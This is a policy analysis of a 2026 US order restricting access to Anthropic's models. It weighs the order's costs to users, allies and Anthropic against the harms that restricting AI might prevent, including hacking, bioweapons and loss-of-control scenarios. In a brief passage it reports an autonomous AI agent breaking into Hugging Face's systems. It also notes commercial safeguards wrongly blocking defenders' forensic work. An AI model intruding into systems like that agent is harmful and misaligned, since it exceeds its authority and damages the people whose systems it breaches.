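Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter came out on Sunday 14 June 2026, and Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening. SC Media later counted 126, and DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported more than 170 by 19 June. DW calls the signatories tech executives, but many were researchers and engineers. SC Media's 126 included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

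The signatories argued that defenders need the best models to repair software before attackers find its flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They also wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, objected that these statements contradict each other. Defenders lost little when Fable was cut off if other models are nearly as good, but its safeguards matter more if it is much better.

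Korman has a point, but on a more charitable reading of the letter, the bypass unlocked only routine work that many models can do, while the full model may still be the best tool for defenders. The order would then have taken a useful tool from defenders to prevent work that other models could already do.

The cutoff most clearly hurt the members of Project Glasswing, who lost access to Mythos 5. Most defenders had never had access to it, which was Korman's other complaint. The American members that the government approved went without it for two weeks, and foreign members for longer. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, so members presumably kept Mythos Preview, which it had shared with about 200 organisations since April. Two weeks is roughly a tenth of the lead over open-weight models in hacking, which AISI estimated at four to seven months. That would be a real loss for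 organisations that protect power grids or browsers, but a much smaller one if Mythos Preview could do most of the same work.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic had to disclose risks to investors when it applied to sell shares to the public in October. It warned that its position on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). There seems to be no public estimate of the sales Anthropic lost in June.

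Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of the cost. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, the three months after the order, up 45 per cent from the second quarter. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, so growth had slowed a lot.

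Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on products. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's other models, and OpenAI had released an impressive rival. Customers also objected that Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days when they use Fable, a rule it adopted before the order to investigate bypasses. Lost confidence may have contributed too, but Anthropic's sales still grew by almost half in three months, so it has not lost most of its customers.

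Investors were not very worried either. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told DW that a prediction market put the chance of Anthropic announcing an offering before November at 85 per cent, almost unchanged after the order. FutureSearch kept its median forecast for the listing date in mid-December, but lowered the chance of a listing before late May 2027 from 88 to 78 per cent, reasoning that regulators would want the company to explain that the government could switch off its main product. Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October, so a delay that long looks unlikely.

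Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the cutoff also hurt research. Up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born, so they argue that a ban on foreigners locks most of these companies' engineers out of their own best models. This overstates the effect, because the export rules do not count citizens or lawful residents as foreign, wherever they were born. But some of Anthropic's researchers did lose access to the model they had built, and regained it only with the exemption of 26 June.

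### How allies reacted

Foreign governments reacted far more strongly than the weeks of lost use would explain. The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, and lost it within days. At the G7 summit in France the following week, Britain asked for an exemption and the Americans refused, DW reports. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. President Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

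These leaders were worried about the next cutoff. In the terms of the formula, that is the cost of lost confidence.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the cutoff with the reaction to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama assured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European courts later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States, and another now faces a legal challenge. The comparison is useful for showing how long distrust can last, but less so for predicting lost sales, since American companies still dominate the European cloud market.

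Kerry also counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects. Governments must have planned most of these before June, because the count appeared less than three weeks after the order. The EU had also launched its programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology at the start of June, before Fable was released. The order gave supporters of this spending a better argument, but nobody seems to have measured how much spending it added.

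A country angered by the cutoff also does not necessarily have an alternative to American AI. Clemens Fuest, the head of the German research institute ifo, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5 per cent, against 75 per cent for the United States. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

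### Did customers turn to Chinese models?

Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the order and write that none was a coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response, but large models take more than a few days to train, so all three were surely in development before the order.

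Their figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage "among the top models". These are shares of different totals. If the top models carried half of all traffic, the Chinese models among them would have handled about 30 per cent of the total, plus whatever Chinese models outside the top group added.

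A bigger problem with using the figures against the June order is that Graylin and Rosenwasser published them on 1 July, so nearly all of the rise happened before the order. They present the rise mainly as evidence that chip controls backfired, but it is weak evidence even for that, because cheap open models would attract programmers with or without controls.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they can change models by editing a line of code. The service measures the amount of text processed, so one program running all night on a cheap model can count for more than thousands of people asking one question each. According to a poll that Carollo and colleagues cite, few ordinary consumers use open models. A proper test would compare the Chinese share in the weeks before and after 12 June with its earlier trend, which Graylin and Rosenwasser don't do. The people who lost Fable could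 also most easily have switched to another American model.

Other countries were already building on Chinese models before the order. K2-Think, a 2025 model from the United Arab Emirates, was built on Qwen. The order may still push some governments toward Chinese models. Leicht expects Chinese open-weight models to be an attractive back-up for some purposes, which is a weaker claim than saying users will abandon American models.

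### What the analysts thought the damage was

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the United States had shown that it controls a chokepoint, as China does with magnets. He expected some countries to choose their own AI even if it was worse, and he expected the costs of a fragmented market and slower growth to build up over time. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objected more to the constant policy changes than to any one restriction. It also pointed out that the ban had shut out foreign safety institutes, which help find out what the models can do.

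R Street argued that the cutoff damaged export controls themselves, because a government that uses them without published criteria, against a company it already dislikes, gives others a reason to doubt its next national security claim. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* gave the calmest assessment. It found that trust between American and European security experts had held up after years of joint work, and it called for a permanent transatlantic forum for such disputes. It argued that Washington needs the forum too, because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all supply parts of the chip industry, so controls on frontier AI can't work without them.

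None of these critics put a figure on the damage, and most wrote within three weeks of the order. They made forecasts about trust, and the German Marshall Fund's observation about security experts is slight evidence against the more pessimistic ones.

Few people outside the administration defended the order without reservation, and most who took its side criticised Anthropic's behaviour. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, told DW that the company took on the functions of a government. The newsletter Forward Future faulted Amodei for refusing to fix the bypass and wrote that nobody had rallied to him, which overlooks the open letter. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* found Anthropic's actions understandable, but raised the sceptics' question of why a company that calls Mythos so dangerous would release Fable at all and then fight a government that was doing what the company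 had asked for.

These are fair criticisms of Anthropic, but they don't justify barring every foreigner in the world. The best defence of the order is that officials had been told of a possible failure in the safeguards on an unusually capable hacking tool, had no law designed for the situation, and used the one power that worked immediately. That would better justify a pause of a few days, while experts checked the report, than one of eighteen days.

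### Why the order ended

The official explanation for lifting the restriction is that Anthropic made a technical fix and a set of promises. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence because it had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained the new classifier, which fits Sacks's statement at the start that the administration would lift the restriction once the company fixed the bypass.

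Allied anger probably mattered less, because a government trying to calm its allies would have relaxed the order for them first. The US government refused Britain's request in mid-June, and when it first relaxed the order, on 26 June, it let only American organisations use Mythos 5.

The order of events also does not suggest that pressure from millions of users forced the change. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and only a small number of users, returned first, to organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable, the model the public wanted, came second. Officials seem to have been more concerned about defenders than about ordinary customers. Public pressure, the lawsuit and competition from China may still have hastened the full reversal four days later. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* notes that the controls ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading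 American one on important security tests.

The reversal is therefore weak evidence that governments abandon restrictions because civilians lose too much. Users had good substitutes and lost little, and officials got concessions before they lifted the cutoff. A ban on all of Anthropic's models, or one lasting a year, would have tested that argument far better.

### What lasted until the end of the year

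Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce, but Anthropic's models stayed on sale afterward. By December the company's Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index and ChatGPT had also gained users, so there was no general move away from American AI. Some governments and banks may still have quietly chosen another supplier for their next system without it showing in the overall figures.

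Anthropic's promises also lasted. It agreed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, set aside computing power for government research, and quickly share reports of serious bypasses. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating how dangerous a bypass is. One criterion is how much the bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. The finding that started the dispute would have scored low on that criterion, and the government might have handled it by phone.

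The threat of another order remained, and companies had already begun to respond to it. OpenAI first released its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

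## When is the harm prevented worth the benefit lost?

A government might reasonably accept a large civilian loss from restricting AI if the restriction prevented a larger harm. Most analysts of the chip controls and the June cutoff looked mainly at the loss. A full comparison also requires estimates of how much damage frontier AI could do and how much of that damage a restriction would prevent. There is much less evidence on either than on what chatbots are worth to their users.

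### The break-even rule

Denial pays when:

**reduction in the probability of catastrophe × size of the harm > forgone benefit**

The harm prevented and the benefit lost have to be measured over the same period, usually a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government wants to prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. To be worthwhile, a restriction that costs users $20 billion a year must cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe by more than two percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to under 3. One that costs $200 million a year must cut it by more than 0.02 of a percentage point, or one chance in 5,000. These costs are close to the rough figures of $18 billion a year for withholding every frontier model from 50 million people and $180 million for the June cutoff.

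The rule depends on how much the restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe, which can be much less than the probability itself. If the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, even a perfect restriction can't lower that by the two percentage points needed to justify spending the $20 billion. If the restriction stops only a tenth of the people who might cause the catastrophe, it lowers the chance by 0.1 percentage points, which justifies the cheap restriction but not the expensive one. A particular restriction may therefore not be worth its cost even if AI is dangerous.

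Two complications make it harder for a restriction to satisfy the rule. The money spent on inspectors, licensing officials and security staff should be added to the benefit lost. A restriction that only postpones a harm by a few months also achieves much less than one that prevents it, unless somebody uses the time to prepare.

### What wide use changes

Critics of nuclear-style denial are right that, if each user loses the same amount, a restriction that affects a hundred times as many users must prevent a hundred times as much expected harm to be worthwhile. But the size of the harm matters just as much as the number of users, and estimates of it vary even more.

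*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts money values on scenarios in which people lose control of AI. It estimates the cost of a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation at $16.7 trillion, based on the fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression. It calls this conservative because the scenario lasts much longer. For the death of nearly everyone, it draws on the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's figure of $600 trillion for human extinction. The table gives the yearly reduction in probability, in percentage points, that each of the two invented restrictions would need to break even.

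| Size of the harm | Restriction costing $200 million a year | Restriction costing $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.2 | 20 |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 | 2 |
| $16.7 trillion (a depression) | 0.0012 | 0.12 |
| $600 trillion (extinction) | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, used a mathematical model to examine the same trade-off for a developer that has built a dangerous but useful AI system. The developer can keep it on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any. Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the system on the developer's servers was best in 31.5 per cent of cases when the benefits of wider access were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5 per cent when they were in the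 highest. It was best in 2.5 per cent of cases when misuse by casual criminals was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when such misuse was in the highest.

In this model, wide benefits count heavily against restriction, but serious misuse can outweigh them. Control was best in 7.7 per cent of all cases with narrower input ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones. The percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges rather than measuring them.

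### If the harm is human extinction

Posner's $600 trillion comes to about $75,000 for each person now alive, far less than the $10 million or more at which American regulators typically value preventing a single death. Even at Posner's figure, a restriction costing $20 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in 30,000. Anyone who thinks such a restriction would reduce the risk by at least that much should favour it, however many people use AI.

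Nobody can measure a probability that small. Insurers can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that with frontier AI, people can't list all the events that might occur. It recommends systematically inventing detailed scenarios before estimating their probabilities. That would help analysts notice dangers they had missed, but they still wouldn't know whether the chance is one in 300 or one in 300,000.

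The same arithmetic can support the opposite policy. If a restriction made extinction slightly more likely, perhaps by worsening the rivalry between the United States and China or by keeping tools from people who work on defences, it would be a terrible policy even if users lost nothing. A supporter therefore has to explain why the restriction would lower the risk at all, and not only how large the possible harm is.

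Some people would reject the money figure. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate and would prevent every later generation from existing, so someone who cares about future lives may think no sum of money could match the loss. Averaging gains and losses over many years also makes most sense for harms that a society can survive and learn from. For extinction, a government might instead set a maximum tolerable risk and look for the way to stay below it that gives up the least benefit. The forgone benefit would then help it choose between restrictions, but not decide whether to have one.

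### Denying AI to a few people

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy for advanced AI that combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant for rival states, which have a great deal to lose. Terrorists and criminals are much harder to deter, so the strategy tries to keep them from getting AI that could help them make biological weapons or attack power grids. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would protect their models from theft and misuse. States and companies would keep building AI and competing to use it well.

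This plan would therefore take away only part of AI's value to civilians. A hospital that keeps its access loses nothing. The losses would come from security measures, checks on customers, harmless requests that models refuse by mistake, and open-weight models that developers would have to keep private. If only one in a hundred of the 50 million users in the earlier example lost $30 a month, the total loss would be $180 million a year instead of $18 billion, and the restriction would need to prevent only a hundredth as much harm to be worthwhile.

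Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that controls modelled on nuclear ones will fail, for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It also has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an "excludable" input that suppliers can reliably keep from others. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese firms can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Finally, refusing to sell chips gives buyers a reason to develop substitutes.

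Their third reason is that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other states treat it. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance. Under the break-even rule, denying someone the best model therefore prevents only the harm they could have done with it beyond what they can do with the second best. The harm prevented and the benefit lost both have to be counted after people have switched to substitutes.

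Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that some dangers do have a threshold. A terrorist group with no trained biologists might fail with one model and succeed with a slightly better one. Horowitz and Kahn consider it uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people this kind of help. They add that more physics doctorates also make it easier for a country to build weapons, yet governments don't regulate degrees the way they regulate weapons. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doctorate takes years and a supervisor gets to know the student, while an AI model can help thousands of strangers at once.

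Their point about substitutes is harder to answer. A terrorist group can't build a chip industry, so a control that would only delay China might stop the group completely. But the group can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else. Denying AI to dangerous people alone therefore works only if the most dangerous models never become open-weight, and preventing that would affect everyone who wants to use those models.

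Horowitz and Kahn don't reject export controls outright. They think controls give the supplier some time before competitors catch up, and that governments should decide how to use that time. For the long run, they prefer safety standards written by specialised bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

### Would the restrictions have to keep expanding?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object that restricting what AI companies may release burdens the people who make tools and everyone who uses them, in order to stop a few people from misusing them. They call an intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs, and the June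 order against Anthropic had all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to every control. They describe limits on chip exports as modest, and they think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They worry about what happens when a government tries to make denying access to AI effective. After restricting chips, it finds that people can still download capable models, so it restricts open weights. People can still reach good models over the internet, so it licenses access. It might end up requiring approval for every new model, or controlling where AI researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop.

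Nuclear controls also needed repeated revision once they were in place. Suppliers added the dual-use list after a treaty member evaded the original rules, inspectors later gained wider powers, and the Suppliers Group tightened its rules on enrichment again in 2011. The argument that nuclear controls, unlike AI restrictions, did not need rebuilding every few years therefore overstates how durable they were.

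Recent AI policy only partly fits their prediction. The US government moved from restricting chips to restricting access to models, and in November 2026 it extended its chip rules to data centres that serve Chinese companies. But it also abandoned the diffusion rule, lifted the June order after eighteen days and approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China. Governments can let a control weaken instead of expanding it. A weaker control blocks less benefit and prevents less harm, so the weakening doesn't show whether the original control was worth having.

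### The AI trilemma

*The AI Trilemma*, which Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations published in Foreign Affairs in February 2026, is about governments that want both security and prosperity. Mallaby explained the argument that June in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and these aims conflict. Innovation drives economic growth and helps the country stay ahead, but it also produces models that criminals could use. Strict rules to prevent criminal use could slow innovation.

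Mallaby would settle much of this conflict in favour of security. He wants a federal agency to test every frontier model before release and block the dangerous ones, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Horowitz and Kahn also list the FDA among their models for governing AI, although it can keep a product off the market. The two sides are therefore closer on testing than their views of the nuclear comparison suggest.

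Mallaby is less worried about China's own power than about Chinese companies publishing the weights of a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. He would relax some chip controls if China agreed to joint limits on open-weight models. He argues that people can easily alter such models for uses their makers never intended, and that nobody can switch them off. He recalls a large cyberattack in Mexico that Anthropic and OpenAI ended by cutting off the attackers' access to their models.

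He also responds to foreign leaders' fear that Washington would cut them off next. Partner countries with a responsible AI safety institute would get their own kill switch, so that European companies would no longer depend on an American president's whims. This would reduce the damage from lost confidence, which was the main harm of the June order. It might also mean keeping copies of the weights in more countries, where more people could steal them.

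Mallaby thinks the country that uses AI throughout its economy will do better than the one that first builds the smartest model, and he admires China's attention to practical uses. This makes his position awkward, because cheap open-weight models are one of the main ways to spread AI through an economy. Limiting only the most dangerous of these models would preserve most of that benefit for now, but more models would reach the limit each year.

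### How likely and how large is the harm?

For hacking, there is at least a rough estimate of the damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion of harm a year. The paper starts with a figure of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, divides it among different kinds of attack, then estimates how many more attacks AI would make possible and how many more would succeed.

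The method is clear, but the researchers chose most of the numbers themselves and offer them as an illustration. The estimated cost of all cybercrime could range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that range alone would put the added harm between $14 billion and $136 billion. The researchers also left out the help that AI gives defenders. About $50 billion of the added harm comes from phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware, which defenders already use AI to fight. If AI helped them cancel half of that $50 billion, the added harm would fall to $43 billion.

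Cybercrime causes a steady yearly loss rather than a possible catastrophe, so the rule is simpler. A restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more harm in a year than users lose. Suppose that withholding every frontier model from 50 million users costs them $18 billion a year and stops half of the $18 billion of added harm from skilled attackers. The restriction then prevents $9 billion of harm and isn't worthwhile. If it also stops a quarter of the cruder crime, it prevents about $21 billion in total and is narrowly worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much of either kind of crime a restriction would stop, and because phishing gangs don't need the best model, I wouldn't treat the second case as likely without evidence.

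The evidence is thinner still on biological weapons, the harm that most worries supporters of denial. AISI reports in its review of AI trends that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. Since May 2025 Anthropic has assumed, as a precaution, that its best models could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that nobody learns from text. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biology and found too little evidence to support a numerical estimate.

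One serious incident in 2026 involved a model that the public could not use. In July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. According to Commey's summary, OpenAI found that the main cause was an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Denying customers access to frontier models would not have prevented the break-in, but better security at OpenAI might have, without any loss to civilians.

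### Can developers separate dangerous uses from useful ones?

The plan to deny AI only to dangerous people depends on recognising them or their requests. Hugging Face's response to the break-in shows how difficult this is. Its staff were investigating the attack and wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers.

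Commey suggests that AI companies could approve emergency responders in advance, or that hospitals and power companies could keep their own vetted model for emergencies. Either would let defenders work without giving everyone the same capability. But we can't judge from one incident how often safeguards hinder defenders, and Hugging Face itself recommended keeping them on commercial models.

Safeguards can be useful even if they don't stop everyone. Skilled attackers can remove them from an open-weight model, but a casual criminal may give up. In Commey's main example, safeguards prevent 62 per cent of casual misuse and make defenders' work 13 per cent less effective. Those numbers are assumptions, but a developer could measure both effects.

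Anterola and colleagues asked how well a company would have to vet its customers to bring the added harm from hacking below $1 billion a year, a figure from Californian law. Vetting would have to cut the harm to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access, and they don't claim that any existing scheme does so. A scheme that falls far short of this target could still be worth its cost, because the break-even rule is much easier to meet. If vetting cost users $180 million a year, it would pay for itself by preventing 0.3 per cent of the estimated $68 billion in harm.

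### How soon do substitutes arrive, and for whom?

Horowitz and Kahn cite substitutes as a reason why denial fails, but a substitute undermines denial only if it reaches the people a government wants to stop. Commey therefore models skilled attackers, casual criminals and defenders separately. Skilled attackers can steal a model, copy its abilities through distillation or buy access through a middleman. In the main example, they take a little over a year on average to get an adequate substitute, while ordinary defenders take about seventeen months.

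After a year of restriction, 39 per cent of skilled attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would still have no substitute for the model. If both groups could use the model equally well, releasing it then would help defenders more. But nearly all casual criminals would also lack a substitute, because they have no good way to get one while every comparable model stays private, so release would help them most. Restriction may therefore be worth keeping even when it delays defenders more than skilled attackers, because it stops a large number of unskilled people.

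Open-weight models shorten everyone's wait for advanced AI, though not equally. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Most petty criminals and small hospitals lack that hardware, so they would have to rent computing power or use a smaller model.

The lag AISI measured in open-weight models' hacking ability can still matter a lot when the best models are improving fast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, a lead of four to seven months would let the best closed models handle tasks about two to three times as long as the best open models could.

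Mallaby suggested in June that a Chinese company might match Mythos within a year. In general ability, one did so sooner. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, scores higher on Raschka's index than any public model had by the end of August. Open models are further behind at hacking, but a plan that depends on keeping this level of ability private for years already looks unrealistic.

### Is resilience cheaper?

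Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For hacking, that includes paying researchers to report software flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators test their systems. For biology, it includes checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and users keep their access. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware and similarly argues that governments should concentrate on protecting and monitoring the systems where people use AI.

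Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is software that searches automatically for security flaws. Anyone can download these programs, which have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a bad period first, when fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

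They call resilience "far less burdensome" than strict nonproliferation but don't estimate its cost. Resilience needs the same cost-benefit test as denial. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, using AI to cancel half of the added phishing, fraud and malware would save about $25 billion a year. A defence programme that achieved this would clearly be worthwhile at $10 billion a year, but not at $40 billion. Taxpayers and the organisations that had to repair their systems would bear most of the cost, rather than people who lost access to AI.

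Governments may also be bad at building resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this requires many agencies and companies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI, checks them and passes the urgent ones to the government and to companies that run critical infrastructure. It was already taking in reports, but the announcement didn't include a count of the flaws repaired.

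Restricting a model can give defenders time to install protection. Commey calculates the chance that a defender finishes before attackers get a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders take about five months on average and attackers a little over a year, a four-month head start gives roughly an even chance. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, even a full year's head start gives only an 11 per cent chance. Spending money to speed up repairs can therefore make a short restriction worth more.

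Resilience is least convincing as a complete alternative to restricting AI when a single failure would be irreversible. A society can't bring back people killed in a pandemic the way a bank can restore its records after an attack. Screening DNA orders might still prevent the pandemic more cheaply than restricting AI would, if it caught nearly every dangerous order.

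## Which restrictions can last on a technology used everywhere?

Few people who want to restrict frontier AI would keep it from the public permanently, and most of their proposals try to preserve nearly all of its civilian benefit. A developer might hold a model back for a few months, give it first to people it trusts, or refuse certain kinds of request. Governments might offer other countries something in return for restraint, or leave the models unrestricted and punish people who misuse them. Companies and the US government tried several of these ideas in 2026, so there is some evidence of how well they work and who objects to them.

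### Delaying a model

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, introduces the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she doesn't accept that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

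Her reason is that although the best model costs more to train each year, any fixed capability gets cheaper to reproduce. The first model to do a task may need a world-class data centre, but often only a couple of years later another can do the same work on a good gaming chip. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that took $1 billion to develop would cost $10 million after four years and $100,000 after eight.

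A government trying to deny that capability to terrorists would have to control more people every year. It could start by watching a handful of companies, but would later have to watch universities and small firms, and eventually anyone with a powerful home computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI restrictions to keep expanding, and by Toner's argument they would do so even if nobody evaded the first rules.

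She would use the delay to prepare. Developers can lengthen the delay by keeping new capabilities private for a while, and researchers can do so by spotting a dangerous capability before it arrives. Her examples include training the staff of power and water companies, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. She admits that this might not be enough if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive within a few years.

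The first months of Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, suggest that defenders can find software flaws much faster than they can fix them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Checking, reporting and repairing them was slower. A six-month delay is much less useful if defenders spend most of it working through known flaws.

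Delaying every new model keeps users permanently behind, and the consumer survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives a rough upper estimate of what that costs Americans. If better models explain the whole rise in value that the survey measured, each month of lag costs the average user about $3.30 a month. For 115 million users, delaying every release by one month would then cost about $4.6 billion a year, and delaying it by four months about $18 billion. Delaying only the dangerous functions would cost far less. To be worthwhile, delaying every release by one month would have to prevent about 7 per cent of the $68 billion in yearly hacking damage that Anterola and colleagues estimate for a model like Mythos Preview.

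### Toner's exceptions

Toner's objection does not apply to controls on whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Training those models takes enormous clusters of chips, so the number of developers to watch stays small. Export controls can limit how many countries or companies assemble hundreds of thousands of chips, even though they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

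A computing threshold has to rise with the frontier. If governments never raise the 10²⁶-operation threshold in several AI rules, it will eventually cover many ordinary developers, just as the old limits on computers came to cover desktop machines. If they do raise it, the rules will no longer cover models that were once at the frontier. Raising it is acceptable if the aim is to track the leading developers, but it will not keep an older, dangerous capability from terrorists.

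She also excludes the risk that people lose control of AI systems themselves, arguing that societies have long experience of criminals getting better tools but none of machines more capable than people. This exception is sensible, but if models become dangerous in themselves at a certain level of ability, the falling cost of training will make that level cheaper to reach too. A limit on training could therefore only give researchers more time to learn how to control them.

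An agreement to limit training would therefore need a plan for relaxing the limit. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none stated what members had to achieve before the treaty could end. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for allowing larger training runs. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to end could spend the last year preparing to race.

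### Giving a model to trusted users first

Delay helps defenders most if they have the model while everyone else waits. When Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026, its partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the flaws the model found, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

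People without access still benefit when a partner repairs software they use. Excluding the public therefore does less harm than the number of people excluded would suggest, at least when the AI is used to find flaws in widely used programs.

The main losers are defenders who are not on the list. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI was running a similar scheme that let approved security researchers use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. The two companies were therefore helping to decide which security firms could use the best tools and so offer the best products.

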